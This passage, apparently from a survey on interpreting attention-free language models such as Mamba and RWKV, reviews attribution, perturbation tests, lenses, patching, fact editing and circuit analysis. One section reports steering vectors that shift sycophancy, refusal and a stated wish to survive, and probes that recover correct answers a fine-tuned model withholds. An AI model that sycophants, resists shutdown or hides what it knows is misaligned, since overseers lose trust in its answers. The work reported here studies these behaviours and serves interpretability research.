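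In Falcon-Mamba-7B, Nguyen and colleagues measured mixing weights rather than the similarity of token vectors. They sampled 200 channels per layer and counted how often the first token's weight passed a threshold. This happened more often in deeper layers, and the first token dominated in the last layers. The result fits their theory, but heavy weights on the first token don't show that the token vectors have converged. Such weights are also surprising in a model family with a strong recency bias. Many channels in the later layers may decay very slowly, which would explain the result, and the recorded step sizes could be used to confirm this.

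*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) attributes the concentration of Mamba's weights to its input-dependent step size. When the researchers also froze the projections that produce the write and read vectors, the weights became almost uniform.

Collapse isn't always harmful. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* finds that moving token vectors closer together can help when the resulting arrangement suits the task. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* compared graph networks and found more collapse with learned attention than with fixed averaging on all three datasets, but fixed averaging was more accurate on only one of those the paper discusses. A low-rank X is therefore weak evidence about performance unless the lost directions carried information that the task needs.

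Wang and colleagues argue that adding layers to a state-space model helps it use distant tokens but also smooths the token vectors. Their remedy, *polarization*, fixes one entry of each transition matrix at one and another at zero. The entry fixed at one never decays, so it keeps old content. The entry fixed at zero stores nothing from earlier tokens, so its mixing matrix is diagonal. Because a product of diagonal matrices is diagonal, this entry provides a path through the recurrences that never mixes tokens, at any depth. In their associative-recall tests, polarization improved accuracy and let deeper models gain more from their extra layers.

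## Attributing an output to input tokens

A frozen mixing matrix shows how one block combined the token vectors it received. After the first layer, each of those vectors already contains information from several tokens, so one block's matrix is not enough to determine which words or image patches led to the model's final output. Attribution methods account for every layer and give each input token a single score.

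### Multiplying the maps with rollout

Rollout, a method first developed for transformers, multiplies the layers' token-to-token matrices. Ali and colleagues adapted it to Mamba:

1. Build the mixing matrix of every channel in every layer.
2. Average each layer's matrices over its channels.
3. Add the identity matrix to each average, to represent the residual connection.
4. Multiply the results, with the first layer on the right, and take the row for the output of interest.

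In an image classifier, that row belongs to the classification token. If the model processes the image in both directions, the matrices for the two directions are added first.

Building the maps takes most of the computation. For 1,000 tokens and 2,048 channels, one layer has about a billion nonzero weights to compute and average. Multiplying the maps takes less computation if the analyst needs only one row, because that row can be multiplied by each layer's map in turn without forming the full product.

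Averaging a token's weights over channels can completely hide its contribution. Suppose a token has weight 1 in one channel and −1 in another, its value is 3 in both, and the output map subtracts the second channel from the first. The token contributes 3 − (−3) = 6 to the output, but its average weight is zero.

Adding the identity matrix also makes rollout depend on the scale of the mixing matrix. In a transformer, each row of attention weights sums to one, so rollout weights the residual connection and the attention layer equally. The rows of Mamba's mixing matrix have no fixed sum. Doubling a Mamba block's read vectors and direct input term while halving its output map doubles the mixing matrix but leaves the block's output unchanged, so rollout would give a different map for the same model.

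Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer. If an image contains a dog and a cat, rollout cannot separate the evidence for "dog" from the evidence for "cat".

### Weighting the maps by gradients

Mamba-Attribution, also from Ali and colleagues, makes the map depend on the class. For each layer, it computes

I + (average gradient ⊙ average mixing matrix)⁺

where the gradient measures how the class score responds to the block's gated output, both averages run over channels, and the superscript + sets negative entries to zero. The method then multiplies the layers as rollout does. It needs one backward pass in addition to the maps.

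After averaging, the gradient has one number per token, while the matrix has one per pair of tokens. The published formula doesn't specify how to expand the gradient to the size of the matrix, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code.

Averaging the gradients and weights separately can still hide a token's contribution. If two channels have gradients 1 and −1 and weights 1 and −1, the product in each channel is 1, which supports the class. But both averages are zero, so the method assigns the token a score of zero. Setting negative entries to zero also removes evidence against the class.

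### Testing a ranking by removing inputs

*Perturbation tests* check whether the tokens that a method ranks highly affect the model's output. Ali and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of an image's pixels and recorded the classifier's accuracy. If the most relevant pixels are masked first, a good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly, so a small area under the accuracy curve is better. If the least relevant pixels are masked first, accuracy should stay high, so a large area is better.

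Zimerman and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet with their whole-block matrices, which include the convolution, activation and gate. The first number in each cell is for masking the most relevant pixels first, and the second is for masking the least relevant first. "Raw weights" averages the maps over layers instead of multiplying them.

| Method | Vision Mamba, recurrence only | Vision Mamba, whole block | Vision transformer |
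|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 17.27 / 34.03 | 13.26 / 47.71 | 20.69 / 40.77 |
| Rollout | 18.81 / 41.86 | 12.83 / 50.04 | 20.59 / 43.53 |
| Gradient-weighted attribution | 16.62 / 39.63 | 11.35 / 51.31 | 15.35 / 48.09 |

The two Vision Mamba columns compare maps for the same classifier, and the whole-block maps are better in all six cases. The transformer is a different classifier, so it may lose accuracy at a different rate under any masking. Ali and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank models by explainability. In their results, Mamba often scored lower than the transformer in both tests, which they suggest may mean that blacked-out patches disrupt Mamba more.

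Subtracting the first number from the second reduces this problem, because a random ranking would give a difference near zero for any model. With gradient weighting, the difference is 23.0 for the recurrence-only maps, 40.0 for the whole-block maps and 32.7 for the transformer. Plain rollout reaches 23.1 with recurrence-only maps, so by this measure gradient weighting helped only when the maps included the rest of the block.

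For language, Zimerman and colleagues tested Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-E, a set of science questions. The activation test adds the most relevant words first, so a higher score is better. The pruning test removes the least relevant words first and measures an error, so a lower score is better. The caption of their results table gives the opposite direction for both tests, but the table's header marks higher activation scores as better. The bold type and the description of the same tests on film reviews are consistent with the header.

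Read this way, the whole-block maps raised the two activation scores from 0.915 to 0.934 and from 0.918 to 0.939, and lowered the pruning errors from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082. These improvements of about 2% and 10–13% are much smaller than those on images.

### Passing relevance backward with MambaLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of one output and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, and so on back to the tokens. Its *conservation rule* requires the total relevance to stay the same at every layer.

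*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) examines where Mamba breaks this rule. It starts with the simplest attribution, which defines each input's relevance as its value times the gradient of the output. This conserves relevance through a linear map without a bias, but three parts of the Mamba block are not linear.

**Activation.** For y = SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid, input times gradient gives

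x · dy/dx = y + x²σ′(x)

For the SiLU activation, xσ(x), multiplying the gradient by the input gives a relevance of xσ(x) + x²σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The second term makes the relevance differ from the output: at x = 2, the output is 1.76 but the relevance is 2.18. MambaLRP removes this term by treating σ(x) as a constant during the backward pass.

**Recurrence.** The gradient also contains terms for the input-dependent decay, write and read coefficients. MambaLRP holds these coefficients constant too. In the earlier four-token example, the last output was 19 and the state before the last read was 9.5. Of this state, 6.5 came from the previous state and 3 from token 4, so the output's relevance splits into 13 for the previous state and 6 for token 4. Repeating the split for earlier states gives 9, 0, 4 and 6 for the four tokens, the same contributions as the frozen mixing matrix gives.

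A Mamba block multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate computed from the same input. With the other coefficients held constant, both factors are linear in the input, so their product is quadratic and input times gradient gives a relevance of twice the output. For example, if the factors are 3x and 2x at x = 1, the output is 6 but the relevance is 12. MambaLRP replaces the product y with 0.5y plus a constant equal to 0.5y, which halves the gradient without changing the output, so the relevance falls to 6.

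MambaLRP sends half the relevance through the recurrence and half through the gate, whereas the whole-block map freezes the gate and assigns it none. Since the gate reads only the current token, that token receives half of the block's relevance regardless of what the recurrence retrieved. Both splits add up to the output, so conservation alone is not a reason to prefer either. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried holding one of the two factors constant and report that the equal split performed better in their tests.

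The method also holds the normalisation divisor constant and uses a separate rule for convolutions. It still assigns no share of the output to biases, so the token scores don't add up exactly to the output.

One forward and one backward pass produce all the scores for an output, without building any token-to-token matrix. The analyst needs access to the model's weights, and memory grows with the length of the text because the backward pass uses stored activations. Each additional output requires another backward pass.

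### How well MambaLRP ranks inputs

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues masked the inputs from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and recorded the score of the predicted class as they did so. Their measure is the area under the score curve for masking the least relevant first minus the area for masking the most relevant first, so higher is better. The table gives results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on film-review sentiment (SST-2), medical biographies and sentence-pair inference (SNLI), and for Vision Mamba-small on ImageNet.

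| Method | SST-2 | Biographies | SNLI | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Input times gradient | −0.04 | −1.43 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.29 | 2.43 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 2.68 |
| Earlier relevance propagation | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 0.90 | 4.72 |

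Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, so it needs many passes through the model. Earlier relevance propagation methods lack the Mamba-specific rules.

Within each column, the methods explain the same model on the same task, so their scores can be compared directly. MambaLRP also had the highest score on the smaller language models. However, the rollout and Mamba-Attribution baselines use recurrence-only maps, so the table doesn't show whether MambaLRP would beat whole-block maps, which did much better than recurrence-only maps on ImageNet. The ImageNet scores can't be compared with those of Zimerman and colleagues, because one set measures class scores and the other measures accuracy.

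The rule for the recurrence matters most. When the rules were removed one at a time, the score on ImageNet fell from 4.72 to 0.14 without the recurrence rule, to 4.02 without the gate rule and to 4.62 without the activation rule. Gradients through the decay and write coefficients therefore seem to make the attributions very noisy.

The researchers also used the method to study long texts. They had Mamba-130M summarise 127 passages of up to 8,192 tokens, and recorded the ten most relevant tokens for each generated word. Most were among the last few tokens, but some came from across the whole passage. To produce the year 1972 in one summary, the model drew on dates much earlier in the text.

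### Splitting a layer's output with LaTIM

LaTIM, from Pitorro and Treviso, computes a contribution vector for every pair of tokens, as described in the earlier discussion of frozen blocks. The analyst can score each vector by its length, which measures the size of the contribution but not whether it pushes the output towards its final value.

A second option, called ALTI, measures how much closer to zero the output would be without the contribution. Suppose two tokens contribute (4, 0) and (−1, 0), which have lengths 4 and 1, so the output is (3, 0), with length 3. Without the first token, the output's length would drop by 2 to 1, so that token scores 2. Without the second, the length would rise to 4, so that token scores zero. The third option, ALTI-Logit, projects each contribution onto the predicted word and combines the results across layers.

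The number of vectors grows with the square of the text length. The standard version also has a decomposition error because of how it treats the activation. In Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters, this error averaged 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third.

Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM on German–English translation, where each translated word should depend mainly on the word it translates. The alignment error rate measures disagreement with reference word alignments, so lower is better. These are results for the first version of Mamba:

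| Method | Layers | 130M model | 370M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | All | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | All | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Recurrence-only map | Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mamba-Attribution | Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| LaTIM, vector length | Best single layer | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | Best single layer | 0.55 | 0.54 |

LaTIM has the lowest error, but only for the best layer. Among the methods that combine all layers, MambaLRP is clearly better. MambaLRP produces a single map for the whole model, so it could not benefit from choosing the best layer.

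In a copying test, models with 13 million parameters repeated a string of 50 tokens, so the maps should show a diagonal line linking each copied token to its source. For Mamba-2, average precision rose from 0.49 with the recurrence-only map to 0.86 with LaTIM's vector lengths. For the first Mamba, it rose from 0.36 to 0.41 with vector lengths and to 0.47 with ALTI. MambaLRP scored 0.22, but the researchers took the other methods' maps from the layer where copying appeared, so this comparison has the same problem.

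Retraining Mamba-2 without the activation removed the decomposition error but lowered the alignment error only from 0.47 to 0.46. Alignment scores are therefore a poor measure of how accurately the method reconstructs the layer.

### Following changes through Gated DeltaNet with DeltaTrace

MambaLRP and LaTIM treat the decay and write coefficients as fixed, so they give a token no credit for changing how long earlier content lasts. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two runs. The model processes the original text in one run, and in the other an end-of-sequence token replaces every token to be explained. Both runs score the same fixed response, and DeltaTrace divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. A token's share is positive if it supported the response and negative if it worked against it.

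Ordinary gradients can't exactly divide a large change among the factors that caused it. Suppose a decay factor is 0.5 in the masked run and 1.0 in the original, and the old state it multiplies is 2 in the masked run and 6 in the original. Their product rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5.

| Rule | Share of the state | Share of the decay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original input | 4 | 3 | 7 |
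| State changes first, then decay | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Decay changes first, then state | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average of the two orders | 3 | 2 | 5 |

DeltaTrace averages the two orders. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, it does this for the whole sequence of memory updates, working backward from the last token:

1. Pass the credit for each output to the query and the state that produced it.
2. Add the credit that reaches this state from later tokens.
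3. Divide the total between the new write and the retained state. The write's share goes to its value, key, write strength and the old content it corrected.
4. Divide the retained state's credit between the previous state and the decay, and continue with the previous token.

Other rules propagate the credit through softmax attention, activations and normalisation, so the method also works on hybrid models. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass. It processes the recurrence in chunks of 64 tokens, so its extra memory grows linearly with text length, although the computation in softmax layers still grows quadratically.

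Liang and colleagues tested two models, but only Qwen3.5-9B has recurrent layers. Their only baseline for that model was FlashTrace, which repeatedly traces the importance of a response back to its sources. Across 13 tasks with 1,243 examples, they measured how much of the annotated evidence each method ranked near the top. They also masked the highest-ranked tokens step by step and computed a deletion score called RISE, where lower is better.

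| Task | Evidence found (%), FlashTrace | Evidence found (%), DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve two values of one key | 60.5 | 83.5 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Retrieve two keys | 52.9 | 71.9 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Retrieve eight keys | 10.7 | 14.6 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Track a variable through ten steps | 81.9 | 94.2 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3 | 95.8 | 0.215 | 0.147 |
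| MATH | | | 0.378 | 0.264 |

HotpotQA asks questions that require combining facts. For that task, the evidence column counts the examples in which a method found every supporting fact.

DeltaTrace had the better RISE score on nine of the 13 tasks. On the other four, which include all three multi-key tasks, it found more of the annotated evidence but had a worse deletion score. A ranking can therefore match the human annotations more closely and still be worse at identifying which tokens change the response.

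Both methods explained the same responses, but the deletion test favours DeltaTrace because it masks text with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its reference run. The evaluation also hides cases where masking a token raises the response's score, because it replaces any rise with the lowest score reached so far. The researchers did not compare DeltaTrace with MambaLRP or LaTIM, so whether it outperforms them is unknown.

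### Whether attention weights are explanations

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began with earlier neural networks. According to Pitorro and Treviso, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and later work showed that these weights can be unfaithful to a model's decisions, while other researchers found them useful for tasks such as translation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) cites another objection, that attention can be manipulated without affecting predictions.

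For example, if two tokens have the same value vector, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Swapping the weights changes which token appears more important, but it doesn't affect any later computation in the model.

These objections also apply to recurrent layers, because a large weight may multiply a tiny value, or later layers may not use the result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues similarly object that attention-based maps can miss a mismatch between attention scores and the tokens that matter.

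Zimerman and colleagues accept that attention isn't an explanation by itself. In their perturbation tests, however, even raw whole-block weights ranked pixels far better than chance, so the weights contain information about what the classifier uses. They also applied the maps to AMPLIFY, a prompting method that uses attributions to improve worked examples. On one reasoning task, a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba improved from 44.5% to 53.1% with recurrence-only maps and to 56.2% with whole-block maps. Across six tests, whole-block maps averaged 1.2 points higher than recurrence-only maps.

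This reply supports using the weights as part of an attribution method, but not reading a single map as the reason for an answer. Gradients, which connect the weights to a particular class, improved both whole-block scores on ImageNet, and MambaLRP, which doesn't use attention maps, did better than the recurrence-only maps.

### What perturbation tests can miss

A masked input is often unlike anything in the model's training data. If blacking out part of an image lowers accuracy, the model may have lost useful evidence, or the black patches themselves may have disrupted its prediction. In a selective layer, masking one token can also change the information the layer keeps about the others.

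End-of-sequence tokens may be an especially disruptive replacement. Parnichkun and colleagues found that the effective state-size of several recurrent models drops at tokens that separate passages. If a model has learned to clear its memory at such tokens, replacing a word with one could also erase information about earlier words. Nobody has checked whether this affects DeltaTrace's results, but repeating its masking test with a different replacement token would help to find out.

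The choice of replacement can change whether one method outperforms another. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) explains the difference between an image and a reference image in VMamba, a vision model that scans images in four directions. Like DeltaTrace, it gives credit to the input-dependent coefficients. It ranked pixels significantly better than MambaLRP when the test replaced them with the mean colour. With blurred replacements, the two methods were equivalent on the larger VMamba model, and MambaLIFT was shown only to be no worse on the smaller one. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

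Kakati and Puhan also found that exact conservation doesn't ensure that the scores predict the effects of interventions. Their scores for the model's internal mechanisms add up to the difference between the two outputs, but the effects of changing those mechanisms are not additive. For example, if a text states a fact twice, removing either copy alone may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer, so no single score per copy can describe all three results.

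Comparison with human judgement is an even less direct test. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps from Vision Mamba with recordings of where people looked. The maps matched human gaze well on medical images. On natural images they covered nearly the same regions as the gaze data, but their intensity had almost no linear correlation with it.

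Such comparisons measure whether a map is *plausible*, meaning it fits what people expect. A *faithful* map shows what the model used, even if people would ignore it. In one ImageNet example, MambaLRP highlighted a Chinese watermark that had influenced Vision Mamba's prediction. A person identifying the object would have little reason to look at the watermark, so a map that correctly revealed this shortcut could score badly against human gaze.

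## Patching, editing and circuits in attention-free language models

Attribution methods divide an output among the input tokens, but they don't show where in the network a computation happens. Causal methods test where it happens by changing an internal quantity, running the rest of the model and recording how the output changes. On transformers, researchers often intervene on a single attention head or on one token's cached key and value. Mamba and RWKV have no such cache, so researchers applying these methods to them from 2024 onwards had to choose something else to change.

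### What an intervention changes in a recurrent layer

Replacing the state at one token affects every later token. If a patch changes the state after token k by δSₖ, the state at a later token i changes by

δSᵢ = (AᵢAᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Aₖ₊₁) δSₖ

Within the layer, this is exact for a patch of any size, because the transitions depend on the layer's input, not its state. In the earlier four-token example, the states were 10, 9, 6.5 and 9.5. Replacing the second state, 9, with 4 changes the next two states to 4 and 7, so the third output falls from 6.5 to 4 and the fourth from 19 to 14.

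In Mamba and the earlier versions of RWKV, a change patched into the recurrent state fades at the layer's decay rates. In a delta-rule layer, later tokens can also erase it by writing under similar keys. To test only one later output, an analyst can use the patched state for that single read and let the recurrence continue from the original state.

The layers above receive altered inputs at every affected position and compute new coefficients from them, so the formula doesn't extend through the whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists several questions that earlier work on transformers has not addressed, including how to trace causal effects across state updates.

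The short convolution causes a different problem because it mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. Patching a token before the convolution therefore changes several writes to the recurrent state. Patching after it changes only one write and leaves copies of the token's original information in the others.

The first version of Mamba also has no heads. Mamba-130M has 24 layers of 1,536 channels, each with its own mixing matrix, whereas Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, has 144 attention heads. There are too many channels to test one by one, and the model does not group them, so most studies intervene on whole layers or on the separate parts of a block.

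### Decoding predictions from intermediate layers

The *logit lens* applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream vector h at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a next-token prediction at every layer. The *tuned lens* first passes h through a learned affine map, Ah + b. A and b are trained separately for each layer so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one.

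The logit lens and the tuned lens need only a residual stream, so Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) could apply both without changes in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They trained lenses for three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

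The logit lens had much higher perplexity in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's. This is because Mamba models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce output scores, not because of their recurrence. A vector that has barely changed since the embedding therefore decodes to the input token itself. The lenses also do not show what the recurrent state contains, since they decode only what a layer has already added to the residual stream.

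### Steering through activations and through the state

Contrastive activation addition changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream while it runs. The researcher first collects pairs of answers to the same questions, one showing the behaviour and one not. The vector is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second, multiplied by a chosen strength.

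Paulo and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a stated wish to survive. Their closest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text, both fine-tuned on the same chat data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it hardly affected sycophancy in either model. These figures make steering look somewhat more effective than it would at a typical layer, because they come from the most effective layer for each behaviour and steering strength.

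A 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 responded less strongly than Llama 2, but more consistently as the strength of the intervention varied. This comparison is weaker evidence about architecture because the two models had different training data.

Paulo and colleagues also introduced *state steering*, which computes the same kind of difference from the recurrent states and adds it to the state. State steering changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-5. When it was combined with ordinary steering, the effect was usually slightly larger than either effect alone but smaller than their sum. The two interventions probably overlap, because a vector added to the residual stream also enters the state through later writes.

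For free text, they added the state vector only once, at the last token before the response. A vector computed from "Use French" minus "Write in English" made RWKV-5 tell a story in French about a dog. RWKV-5 has fixed decay rates, so how fast the added vector fades from each state channel is known in advance. The story may stay in French after the vector has faded, because each French word the model writes makes the next one more likely. The paper gives only examples of such stories, with no success rate and no test of how long the vector itself affects the output.

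### Finding correct answers that a model does not give

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations still contain the right answer when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven sets of yes-or-no questions so that the models answered correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on residual-stream activations from easy Alice questions and applied them to hard Bob questions.

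Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5. Six types of probe averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on the transformer BTLM. The eleven results for one of the BTLM probes average 0.71, but the paper's summary table lists 0.52, which would make Mamba look far easier to probe.

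Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Mamba, most probes reached 0.98 on sentiment but were at chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. On one of those tasks, the model itself scored only 0.59 on hard Alice questions, so there was little knowledge to find. The probes show that the correct answer is often readable from the residual stream, but not that the model uses it or that the state holds it.

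### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied activation patching to Mamba-2.8B. The procedure uses three runs:

1. Run the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and store its activations. The correct answer is basketball.
2. Run it on the same prompt with Pelé as the subject, which changes the answer to soccer.
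3. Repeat the second run, but replace one activation with its stored value from the first.

The *indirect effect* is the share of the lost probability that the patch restores. If basketball has probability 0.8 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.45 in the third, the effect is (0.45 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5.

On average over 400 facts, patching the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier work on GPT models had found the same pattern. At the last prompt token, the effect jumped to its maximum after layer 46 of 64, so most of the relevant information reaches that position by then.

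The roles of Mamba's components were harder to separate. In Pythia-2.8B, the feed-forward networks had strong effects only at the subject, which suggests that they retrieve the fact. In Mamba, the output of the recurrence had strong effects only at the end of the prompt, much like attention, but no component had strong effects only at the subject. The gate came closest, but its effects were weak.

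Sharma and colleagues then restored the residual vector at the subject while holding one component at its value from the second run. Holding the output of W_o fixed weakened the recovery most, and they conclude that W_o has the largest role. But this comparison favours W_o, because fixing its output also blocks the recurrence and the gate that feed it. As a check, they subtracted the separate effects of the recurrence and the gate from the effect of W_o's output, and a strong effect at the subject remained. This check assumes that the effects are additive, although the gate multiplies the recurrence's output.

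### Editing a fact

ROME, or rank-one model editing, changes a fact by changing one weight matrix. It treats the matrix W as a store that maps a key vector for the subject, k\*, to a value. It finds a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer, then adds a matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*. The simplest such matrix is

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

This update leaves the output for any key orthogonal to k\* unchanged. The delta rule at full strength makes the same correction to a state, but this update changes a weight matrix, so it lasts for all texts. ROME's own update also accounts for the distribution of other keys, so that it changes their outputs less.

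In transformers, researchers apply ROME to the feed-forward networks. Mamba has none, so Sharma and colleagues applied it to each of the three large linear maps in a block: W_a, which feeds the convolution and recurrence; W_g, which produces the gate; and W_o. They edited 2,000 facts at each layer and measured whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether this held for paraphrases, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed intact.

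Editing W_a, W_g or W_o worked across a range of early and middle layers, and W_o gave the best overall scores. Edits to W_a in early layers generalised poorly to paraphrases, while edits to W_g failed abruptly at some middle layers. For both W_g and W_o, performance fell after about layer 43, close to where information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt.

The success criterion is fairly lenient, since the new answer only has to rank above the old one and need not be the model's top prediction. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model stored the fact at the edited site. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers, which found that the sites where patching has the strongest effects are not always the best ones to edit.

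They also tested whether a single linear map could replace the computation that turns a subject's vector into an answer. For each relation, such as a country's capital, they averaged the model's Jacobian over five examples. The resulting map gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations, compared with 11 in Pythia. In both models it failed on relations with many possible answers.

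### Knocking out token-to-token weights

Attention knockout blocks one token from attending to another and measures how much the correct answer's probability falls. Sharma and colleagues first tried to reproduce this in Mamba by subtracting one token's contribution from the recurrence's output at a later token. Mamba could often still access information from the blocked token, because the convolution had copied it into the next three writes to the recurrent state.

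In the earlier convolution example, token 2 reached the fourth output only through such a copy, so setting token 2's weight in the recurrence's matrix to zero would not change that output.

They concluded that an exact correction was difficult because a nonlinear activation follows the convolution. Holding the activation factors fixed, as in the whole-block matrix, would supply the missing terms, but the chosen token would still influence the decays and other coefficients. Instead, they replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average vector, which blocks its path to all later tokens at once.

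Blocking the subject in ten layers at a time affected Mamba-2.8B most in the earliest layers and again in layers 43 to 48. The early effect is probably because the model needs to combine the several tokens of a name. Blocking the other words of the prompt in the early and middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, again intervened on single pairs of tokens. They set the chosen entries of the mixing matrix to zero in every channel of Mamba-1 and every head of Mamba-2, for nine consecutive layers at a time. Using 672 facts that all their models recalled correctly, they blocked the path from different parts of the prompt to the last token. Falcon-Mamba is a 7-billion-parameter model with the Mamba-1 design.

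| Blocked source | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large drop in late-middle layers | The same | The same |
| Words stating the relation | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Large drop in early layers |
| Last token itself | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect | Little effect |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect |

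The result for subject words confirms what Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 and extends it to Mamba-2. The results for relation words seem to conflict, since Endy and colleagues found that these words matter only in later layers. But they blocked only the path to the last token, while the earlier study blocked the paths to all later tokens. Both results would follow if Mamba first spreads information about the relation among the middle tokens and later passes it to the last token.

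The main difference between Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 is the role of the last token. Blocking the last token's weight on itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this. Because of the convolution, the write at the last token also contains the few words before it, so this intervention removes more than one token's content. But Mamba-2 has the same kind of convolution, so the convolution alone can't explain the difference. Zeroing weights may also produce activations the model never encountered in training, which makes a rise in probability hard to interpret.

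Information may still flow when these tests show a weak effect, because the knockout does not remove the copies made by the convolution. Window size also affects the results. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the smallest Mamba's layers, and blocking that many hurt it much more than the larger models.

Mamba-1 has no heads, so Endy and colleagues grouped its channels by their learned decay. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest-decaying third did almost nothing. The test partly guarantees this result, because fast-decaying channels have weights near zero over long distances, leaving little to remove. Still, the result shows that an analyst tracing distant facts can usually ignore the fast-decaying channels.

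### The indirect-object circuit in Mamba-370M

A *circuit* is a small subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for one in a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. In the task, each text names three people, then says that two of them, again by name, gave an object to someone. The model must complete the text with the third person's name, which it does correctly about 96% of the time.

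Replacing a layer's input with its input from a prompt with different names had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39. To find which layers move information between tokens, the researchers gave every layer's convolution its input from the altered prompt, then restored the correct input one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set of restored layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so it seems to mostly process each token separately.

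Layer 39 stored each name one position late. Its state changed most at the token after the name, so either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved the name. The researchers patched the convolution's terms separately and found that the important term was the one that brings in the previous token, so the shift happens inside layer 39. They don't know why the model does this.

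They then replaced names by subtracting a name's average vector from the recurrence's input at the position after the name and adding another name's average. This changed the model's answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they transferred poorly to the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time. An earlier layer must therefore mark repeated names, because layer 39's convolution can't reach back far enough to detect them.

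Ensign and Garriga-Alonso interpret the result as evidence that the state stores names linearly, but it more directly shows that the input to the recurrence represents names linearly. That input also determines the decay and the read and write vectors, so replacing a name may change more than the stored value.

Patching layer 39's state changed the answer at every position from the token after the altered name to the end of the prompt, as expected given that state patches persist. Patching the layer's output changed the answer only at the last token. Layer 39 therefore appears to carry the names in its state and write the answer into the residual stream at the last token.

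To find the rest of the circuit, they used edge attribution patching, an automated method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection. They considered connections between whole layers, plus the embedding and the output, which gives 1,225 possible connections. In a transformer, the connections usually run between heads and feed-forward networks. After a second method pruned connections inside the layers, the remaining circuit reached 88% accuracy on new examples.

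The circuit is only partly understood. The researchers didn't determine what most of the layers before layer 39 contribute, or how the layers after it turn its output into a name. They also found that removing about half the model's layers, in the right order, had little effect on accuracy. A component outside the circuit may therefore still have a role in the intact model.

### The one-position shift and shared features

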